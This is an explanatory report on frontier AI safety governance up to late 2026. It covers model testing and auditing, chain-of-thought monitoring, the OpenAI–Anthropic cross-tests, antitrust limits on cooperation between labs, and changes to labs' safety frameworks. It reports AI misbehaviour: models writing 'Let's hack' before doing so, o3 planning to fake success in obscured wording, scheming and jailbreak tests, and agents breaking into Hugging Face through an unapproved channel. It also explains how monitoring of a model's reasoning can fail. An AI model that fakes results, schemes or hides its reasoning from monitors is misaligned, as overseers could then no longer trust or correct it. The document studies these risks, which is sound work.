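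Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, so that labs, testers and governments can be clearer about what a test involved:

| Level | What testers can do | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts and read the answers, with little background information | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Also retrain the model and see some of its internal workings, with substantial information | Large jumps in capability |
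| 3 | Examine and change the model's internal states, with comprehensive information | When the decision to release depends on the results |

Deeper access can partly make up for a short test. Testers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers need fewer runs to estimate how often it would give a dangerous one. But testers need time to use the access they get, so hundreds of pages of internal results add little to a three-day test. Deeper access also makes it easier for someone to leak or steal the lab's secrets, although Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage this risk with precautions common in other industries.

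Miles Brundage, a coauthor of the 2019 paper on cooperation between labs, wants to go further and audit the companies as well as their models. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose that auditors also examine a lab's security, internal use of AI and safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Audit findings would lapse when a system changed enough to invalidate them, so a single test before launch would matter less.

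Tests before a launch also come too late for some dangers. A lab may use a model internally long before releasing it, and during that time a misaligned model could sabotage research or interfere with the training of its successor. The Future of Life Institute notes that outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely inside the company. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders need access like an employee's to catch such problems.

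Another option is to make labs wait before they use a new model themselves. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang suggests a legal minimum wait of 10 days, which might later rise to 90. A lab would register each checkpoint with an auditor and could use it only for safety testing until the period ended, though it could keep training the model. If the rule covered every frontier lab, none would fall behind the others by waiting.

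## Where rivals cooperated on safety in 2025

OpenAI and Google DeepMind were in dispute over their Olympiad announcements in July 2025, but that month their researchers also worked together on safety. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, asked labs to consider how their decisions affect people's ability to read a model's reasoning. Of the paper's 41 authors, 22 worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Others came from Meta, Amazon, METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, but none from xAI or a Chinese lab. All signed as individuals, so the paper did not bind any company.

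That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models. Rivals have rarely cooperated more closely than this, partly because an agreement between competitors can break the law even if its purpose is safety.

### Why people can read a model's reasoning

A model is monitorable if a reader can tell from its chain of thought what it is doing. The reader is usually another AI model, which flags suspicious passages so a person can review them or a program can block the action.

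On hard problems, a model has to write down intermediate results, using its chain of thought as working memory. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass information up through a fixed stack of layers. To send a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, the model has to write it as text and read it back. A network with 100 layers can do about 100 steps in a row before it has to write something, but if it writes 1,000 pieces of text, it can do up to about 100,000.

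Models learn to write from human text and mostly use words as people do, though they could in principle use them as a private code. They also often write more than they need to. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. When a lab rewards only the final answer, the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent.

If a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the model is safe. Some dangerous actions may also take little reasoning, especially once people trust AI systems with important decisions.

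### How competition could make reasoning unreadable

Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile because it depends on how labs happen to train their models. Training on human text keeps a model's reasoning close to ordinary language, but reinforcement learning rewards any reasoning that gets results, whether or not people can read it. In earlier experiments, language models trained with reinforcement learning drifted from readable English. Labs have strong competitive reasons to do more of this training, as xAI did with Grok 4.

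Every word of reasoning also takes computation. A lab can save money by rewarding shorter chains of thought, but the model may then leave out important steps. Researchers are exploring latent reasoning, in which a model sends lists of numbers back through its network instead of words. Such a model might not need to write down any of its thoughts. If latent reasoning models were faster or cheaper, a lab that refused to build them would fall behind.

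A lab may also train a model to make its chain of thought look good. Embarrassing passages create legal and reputational risks if users can see them, and the easiest remedy is to train the model not to write them. OpenAI had warned against such training when it released o1. Training only the answers can also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

Labs therefore have to give up some capability, speed or money to keep reasoning readable. DeepSeek gave up a little capability to keep R1's reasoning in one language. Korbak and colleagues suggest steps that could require larger sacrifices, such as going back to an earlier checkpoint if the reasoning of later ones is harder to read, or deciding against a new design. In Askell and colleagues' model of two companies, such sacrifices add to what a careless company gains when its rival is careful.

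The paper allows for a small loss of readability if training the reasoning directly made a model much safer. It also recommends that labs publish monitorability scores in system cards, so rivals could see which labs are making sacrifices to keep reasoning monitorable. OpenAI has since said it wants monitorability to be the first safety threshold that labs share.

### Whether it is still readable

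Labs need a way to measure readability before they can publish scores. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model grade the text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the reasoning behind the answer). It also cites earlier experiments in which models had to reveal their reasoning once tasks were hard enough. Another experiment, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, tested whether models could work on malicious tasks unnoticed. The models of the time could not do so when researchers monitored both their reasoning and their outputs.

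Findings from 2026 are more mixed. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites MonitorBench, a set of tests in which monitorability was lower when a planted hint mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps before it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) makes the claim in its title. Claude Mythos Preview's unwritten suspicions of being tested are further evidence that the written reasoning, though still useful, leaves things out.

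Labs may be able to make a model's reasoning more readable on purpose. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) said they might have to do this or train a second model to translate the reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a way to train for readability directly. A lab that does this is again shaping the text it wants to rely on, so it would need to check that the reasoning had become more informative and not just tidier.

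Outsiders often can't read a model's original reasoning text. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI still gives customers only summaries, as it did with o1. Google shows the full text in one of its own tools but not to programs that connect to its models. Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw text.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

On August 27, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published results from its own safety tests of the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, because these would have interfered with the tests, but the models kept their safety training.

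| What OpenAI tested | How | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Users tried to trick the model into revealing it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 versions | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models |
| Getting facts right without web access | Questions about real people and other facts | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 answered far more often but made more errors |
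| Scheming | 13 scenarios, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; there was almost no difference between the companies |

OpenAI's staff read the jailbreak results and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader, which often marked polite refusals as failures. OpenAI had also designed most of the scheming scenarios to catch its own smaller reasoning models, so the comparison between the companies was uneven.

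OpenAI also compared how readable the models' reasoning was. o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4's reasoning was often harder to interpret. But when faced with an impossible programming task, o3 wrote "Use vantage illusions circumvent walkway illusions" while planning to fake success. OpenAI called such examples highly atypical, since it had designed the scenarios to put models under stress. Still, o3's wording looks like the drift away from ordinary English that Korbak and colleagues had warned about.

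Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic argued that labs should compare notes because no single team can think of every useful test. OpenAI said that some of Anthropic's tests, such as those for whistleblowing, helped it check its models in unusual situations.

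The exercise covered only models that were already public, so it could not have delayed a release. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5. OpenAI wrote that more standardized tools would make "future iterations even easier", but it is unclear whether there have been any. A year later, Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* described the labs' remaining cooperation and mentioned no second round.

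### Why such cooperation is rare

Giving a rival access to an unreleased model reveals how capable the model is and perhaps when it will come out. Testing also takes researchers and computing time that a lab could spend on its own models, and any flaw it finds helps a competitor improve its product. But OpenAI found the tests fairly simple to run, so the effort alone is a weak explanation for why companies of this size would avoid them.

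The labs often cite competition law as a reason for limiting cooperation. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that it may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models when they evaluated each other's systems. Just Security gives the example of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. American labs accuse Chinese labs of large-scale distillation, and all of the American labs would benefit from stopping it. Yet the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, testified that its members had not discussed how to counter it because of antitrust concerns.

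This is fairly good evidence that the fear is real, since the labs had a commercial reason to cooperate and still held back. But it comes from people who want the law changed. The Just Security article is by two people who had developed a proposal for an exemption.

### When a safety agreement is lawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the reason for them. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output.

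Felstead thinks joint testing and sharing reports of safety incidents would probably survive a court case, but price floors for safer models would not, even if the companies wanted the money for safety research. The hardest case is an agreement to pause development, because a pause limits output.

Felstead examines a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and other labs pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange this:

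| Arrangement | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each lab signs its own contract with one auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any lab | Significant, but easier to defend |
| Pausing agreement | The labs promise each other to pause | High, because a court could find it automatically illegal |
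| Legal requirement | A law orders labs to pause | None |

The legally safest arrangement that labs could make on their own is also the weakest. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) notes that tens of thousands of people signed an open letter in 2023 asking all labs to pause for six months, and no lab did. To trust a pause, each lab would want firm promises, checks and penalties for cheating, but these would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement.

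Safety may not be a defense either. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. Courts have also allowed some limits on competition where a product could not exist without them, as with sports league rules.

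A company's lawyers have to consider that private plaintiffs can collect three times their damages if they win, and that states can sue even if the federal government approves of the agreement. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, as Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported.

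### What a safe harbor would change

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would create a safe harbor, a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. Companies could share information about serious AI risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. They could also agree to delay training or releasing a model. They would first have to tell the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and the scope of the delay, but they would not need its approval.

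If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did served another purpose. That could be hard to show, because a joint delay also saves money and eases the pressure from rivals. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk. But the companies' notices would be confidential, so the public might never learn that the labs had agreed to slow down.

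Critics suspect the labs' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration described the companies' bid for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. One warned that industries have often set "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

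Others think the labs could do more without a new federal law. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes give them some protection. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state government could authorize safety agreements despite federal antitrust law.

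Labs can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but an answer often takes months. General guidance would help with routine cooperation, though it would not stop customers or states from suing. In December 2024, regulators withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones. When companies had similar fears about sharing information on cyberattacks, regulators issued guidance in April 2014 and Congress passed a law 20 months later. If the time horizon of AI models kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 47-fold in 20 months.

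## How companies rewrote their safety rules, April 2025 to mid-2026

Because labs risked an antitrust case if they agreed to slow down, much depended on the safety frameworks each had adopted alone. Between April 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rewrote theirs. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause when its safeguards weren't ready, partly because it did not expect its rivals to pause either.

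### OpenAI's new thresholds

OpenAI replaced its 2023 *Preparedness Framework* with a new version on April 15, 2025. The new version covers severe harm, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and Critical capability if it creates a new kind of risk.

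In biology, for example, a High model could help a novice with basic technical training make a known weapon, and a Critical model could help an expert develop a new one. In AI research, a High model would be as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A Critical model would be a superhuman researcher, or would speed up progress so much that, for several months, advances like the one from o1 to o3 took about four weeks each.

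| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| To release a model | Every score medium or lower with safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| To keep developing a model | Every score high or lower with safeguards | For a Critical model, halt until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| Persuasion | One of four scored areas | Outside the framework |
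| Autonomy | One of four scored areas | OpenAI tracks self-improvement, and only researches long-range autonomy and self-replication |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Scored with other weapons | Research only |

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. But that limit applied to the risk score after safeguards were counted, so both the old and new frameworks let OpenAI release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards are good enough. The main change is that the remaining risk no longer has to meet a fixed score. Instead, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, judges whether that risk is small enough.

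OpenAI's framework requires it to halt work on a Critical model, but OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It may therefore replace the rule before it ever applies.

OpenAI dropped persuasion because it now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, such as a ban on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. One outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally that companies might downgrade risks just as AI systems were getting close to posing them. Her worry applies more to long-range autonomy than to persuasion. OpenAI made long-range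 autonomy a research topic because it thought its account of the danger wasn't mature enough, even though models' time horizons were growing quickly.

OpenAI also changed its testing, explaining that reasoning models let it release better models more often and that its tests had to keep up. It now runs automated tests on every covered model, and its Safety Advisory Group decides whether to add slower work, such as laboratory studies or outside evaluations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". According to the newsletter Obsolete, Adler meant that OpenAI had abandoned a promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned for risky fields such as bioengineering.

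### OpenAI's clause about rivals

If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may require less of itself in the same area. It attached four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
2. It judges that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
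4. It stays more protective than the rival, and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the clause among the update's improvements. Critics saw it as an invitation to race. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

Having to acknowledge the change publicly is probably the strongest restraint, because outsiders would know that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards and could hold it responsible. But the framework sets no deadline for the announcement.

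The condition about overall risk is weak in the situation the clause is meant to cover. Once one company has released a model that helps novices make biological weapons, a second such model adds less danger than the first. OpenAI, and every lab after it, could then argue that its release would make no meaningful difference to overall risk.

Staying more protective than the rival sets a minimum standard, but almost any safeguard would meet it if the rival had none. OpenAI would also have to know how well the rival's safeguards work, but labs disclose only part of what they do.

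OpenAI judges all of this itself. Its safety group advises, its leaders decide and its board oversees them, as under the 2023 framework. One former employee told Obsolete that, even from inside, it had been hard to tell what OpenAI had promised and whether it had followed through.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. As written, the four conditions don't cover this judgment, so a rival's careless release could lead the group to accept weaker safeguards without any announcement.

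### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards for a model weren't ready, Anthropic would first try a quick substitute, such as blocking some answers. If that wasn't enough, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

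By then, Anthropic had loosened some details of its rules. In October 2024 it began testing every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had led its teams to rush. It also decided that early signs that a model could copy itself would no longer automatically trigger level 3 safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first applied those safeguards, it stopped requiring them to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get help through a jailbreak than through a stolen model.

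A footnote in version 2.2 also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not promise to stay more careful than the rival. In 2023, Anthropic was still leaving rivals' models out of its risk comparisons.

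Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update so far. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic put its most demanding standards in the second group and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

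Anthropic's main reason was that a careful lab can't make the world safe by itself. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told TIME, in remarks relayed by Semafor, that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

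Anthropic gave other reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other labs to act, but the tests were too ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave unclear results, and stronger models are out by the time such studies finish. Some of the protections Anthropic might need later may also be impossible for one company to provide alone. The research organization RAND has said that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

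Competition was therefore one reason among several, and Anthropic gave up the broader promise before competition made it expensive to keep. The company says it put its level 3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and that the situation it fears, in which one lab pauses while careless rivals press on, "has not yet arisen". The footnote already allowed Anthropic to respond if a careless rival appeared.

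According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything. A member of Anthropic's board defended the new policy as more flexible than binding the company in advance. The board had always had the power to change the policy, so the company followed its own procedure. But because the board had that power, rivals could never have relied on Anthropic to pause, which gave them little reason to be careful in return.

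### What Anthropic promised instead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. It demands more disclosure than version 2.2 and less restraint:

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Use a substitute, withdraw the model or pause training | Anthropic may always pause, but promises to delay only in certain situations |
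| Reports | Summaries of capability and safeguard reports with each release | A Risk Report every three to six months on all released models and the riskiest internal ones |
| Outside review of the risk assessment | Optional in most cases | Compulsory if a model passes the AI research threshold and the public report omits important information |
| Who approves | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | The same two, plus the board and the oversight trust if comparisons with rivals play a major role |

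The last row is a useful check. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model because its rivals' models are just as risky, it must describe what it knows about those rivals and get explicit approval from both bodies. It must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk.

Anthropic also sets itself public safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, but it doesn't treat them as binding. By April 2026 it had met two of them. One was to launch several ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than completing them successfully.

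Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, unless it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its own model is safe, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

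None of these promises requires a company to delay when it is in a close race with a careless rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, this is also when the leader cuts its precautions. The second promise depends on the kind of trust between labs that Askell and colleagues recommended.

"Highly capable" means past the AI research threshold. A model passes it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress and seems likely to speed it up further. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that the second test isn't met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

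The Risk Reports have given outsiders more to examine. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) defends eight claims about misaligned models and lists ways its argument could be wrong, such as models detecting that they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that it had done so. METR could also disagree publicly, but it published its review in November, almost four months after the date it was assessing.

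### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind updated its framework in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. In the September version it added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, five months after OpenAI, a competitor with similar models, had dropped persuasion from its own framework. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* quotes Google's definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes situations.

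Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, added warning levels below the critical capability levels. It also introduced a stricter security standard for three types of dangerous capability (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+*). Before Google releases a model widely, an internal body has to approve a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risks are acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on the Frontier Risk newsletter, judges the update an improvement overall but finds the governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

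Google acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if most of the industry adopts them, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies. A thief can steal from whichever lab has the weakest security, so Google has a reason to want common rules, but the acknowledgement doesn't specify what Google would do without them. Semafor reported that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

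Meta and xAI also have frameworks. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped shape the five criteria OpenAI uses to choose which risks to track. Before the 2026 rewrites, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published policies.

### Whether a careful lab should hold back alone

Suppose two labs, A and B, are equally capable. B has released a model with weak safeguards that creates a 5% chance of a catastrophe. A could release its own model now, which would add a 1% chance, or wait a year for safeguards that remove that risk. The total risk is 5% if A waits and about 6% if A releases now, unless staying at the frontier helps A make B safer. For example, A might discover a safeguard that B adopts, or persuade a government to regulate B. Releasing now is safer only if staying at the frontier lets A lower the risk from B by more than about one percentage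 point.

The argument that a careful lab protects no one by falling behind depends on how much influence the lab has when it keeps up. Anthropic has some evidence of influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks after its first policy, and OpenAI acknowledges that its capability and safeguard reports parallel Anthropic's. But Anthropic was setting a stricter standard in these cases, so they don't show that a lab gains influence by relaxing its standards to keep up.

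The argument against these clauses is that if every lab has one, the least careful lab sets the standard for all of them. Suppose labs A and B both adopt OpenAI's clause, and their safeguards rate 8 and 6 out of 10. If A decides that B's safeguards aren't comparable, it can lower its own to just above 6. B can't follow, because it would have to stay above A, so the decline stops there.

That works only if the labs can measure each other's safeguards accurately. Suppose each lab underrates the other's safeguards by one point and keeps its own 0.1 above that estimate. A thinks B is at 5 and drops to 5.1. B thinks A is at 4.1 and drops to 4.2. A then drops to 3.3, and each lab still believes it is the more careful one. Anthropic's 2025 footnote had no such floor, so under it the labs could have fallen just as far even if they had judged each other accurately.

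Anthropic argues that the best solution is for outside bodies to decide whether each frontier developer has made a good enough case for safety. A lab would then have less reason to guess what its rivals were doing, and it could not exempt itself.

No lab is known to have invoked its clause. OpenAI would have to announce that it was invoking its clause, but it could consider rivals' releases in its ordinary decisions without an announcement. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without needing the footnote. Even so, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up.

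## How the labs' strategies diverged as AI began to build AI, November 2025 to November 2026

A lab can use a new model for its own work without releasing it. During 2026 the leading labs gave their models more and more of the work of building AI, so a model could speed up the race or do damage before any customer had access to it.

### The lead changes hands

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. It scored 154 (with a margin of error from about 152 to 158) on Epoch AI's capabilities index, four points more than GPT-5. Two weeks later, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to put off projects such as advertising so they could improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11.

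Google led only briefly before new models from Anthropic and OpenAI put it behind again, according to *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. In April 2026, after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, Google cofounder Sergey Brin urged hundreds of employees at a meeting to move faster.

Google's next flagship model came late. In *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, Mills (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May that the next major model would come out in June, but it missed that date. By August, Google had delayed the model by two months because it still lagged in areas such as coding. The delay left more time for safety testing, but Google was waiting for better performance.

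On August 5, Google reorganized DeepMind. Demis Hassabis became chair, with fewer management duties, and his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over as chief. The two original technical leads of Gemini quit to found a startup, and some teams moved out of DeepMind into the rest of Google. The Business Times ties these changes to Google's effort to build the best model.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and launched it on October 13. In Google's launch results, Argon had the best score on 13 of 19 tests, tied on one and lost on five, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026). Ten of Argon's scores came from Google's own measurements. Bloomberg reported that some Google employees found the model lacking, which Google called inaccurate.

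So in October 2026 at least three labs were close, and which one led depended on the test.

### What each lab bet on

Anthropic focused on coding agents, which it sold to businesses and used for its own research. The writer Benjamin Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year up to mid-2026, while OpenAI's was growing three- to fourfold. A lab with more revenue can buy more computing power, which helps it build its next model. When a company that sells coding agents improves them, it also helps its own engineers, who use the same agents.

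In April 2026, Anthropic gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations, which were to use its hacking skills to find and repair flaws in important software. This kept the model away from most criminals. It also meant Anthropic's staff could work with a better model than nearly all of its customers.

OpenAI built systems that work for longer and in larger numbers. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its coding model from November 2025, could keep working for more than 24 hours in OpenAI's tests. When the record of its work approached the limit of what it could process at once, the model summarized the record and continued from the summary. When several agents work together, one agent can divide up a job, assign the parts to the others and combine their results. OpenAI had announced in October 2025 that it wanted an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

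Multi-agent systems are harder to supervise than a single agent, because some agents act on what others write, and a person can read only a little of it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had found an unapproved way to communicate broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

Google relied on its computing power and products. It designs its own AI chips and can put a new model into services that billions of people already use. It also moved toward its rivals' market. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the model as one for coding, office work and cyber defense. Like Anthropic, Google first gave its model to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. Google also took part in the US government's voluntary process for checking models before release.

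Argon's restricted period lasted 13 days, the same as GPT-5.6's in the summer. That is long enough to catch an obvious problem with the safeguards, but it gives defenders little time to fix software.

Leading Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Zhipu kept publishing their models' weights and charging low prices. Publishing weights limits how long restricting another model's release can help. For example, Epoch AI's report on the hacking skills of Zhipu's open GLM-5.3 came six months after Mythos Preview.

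### How much of the research AI does

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it more strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help. By that definition, Anthropic wrote, "We are not there yet". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Partial automation is much harder to measure than full automation, and the labs measure it differently.

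Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on September 17, 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The paper measures how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where its computing power goes.

Anthropic had its own models rate pieces of research and engineering work on a scale from Epoch AI. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully on its own. Leading means making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI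 development*).

The share of the research that Claude leads doesn't measure how much Claude speeds it up, though. Claude could lead a quarter of the research without making it faster, or double its speed while people made every decision. The ratings also come from the kind of model being rated.

The second measurement covers the roughly 30,000 agents working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. A screening system checks every action before an agent carries it out. That month it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the system let through.

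How Anthropic divides its computing power bears directly on whether racing crowds out safety. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%. KSL reports that Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because work that helped safety and capability equally was counted as capability work.

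#### Why staff estimates are unreliable

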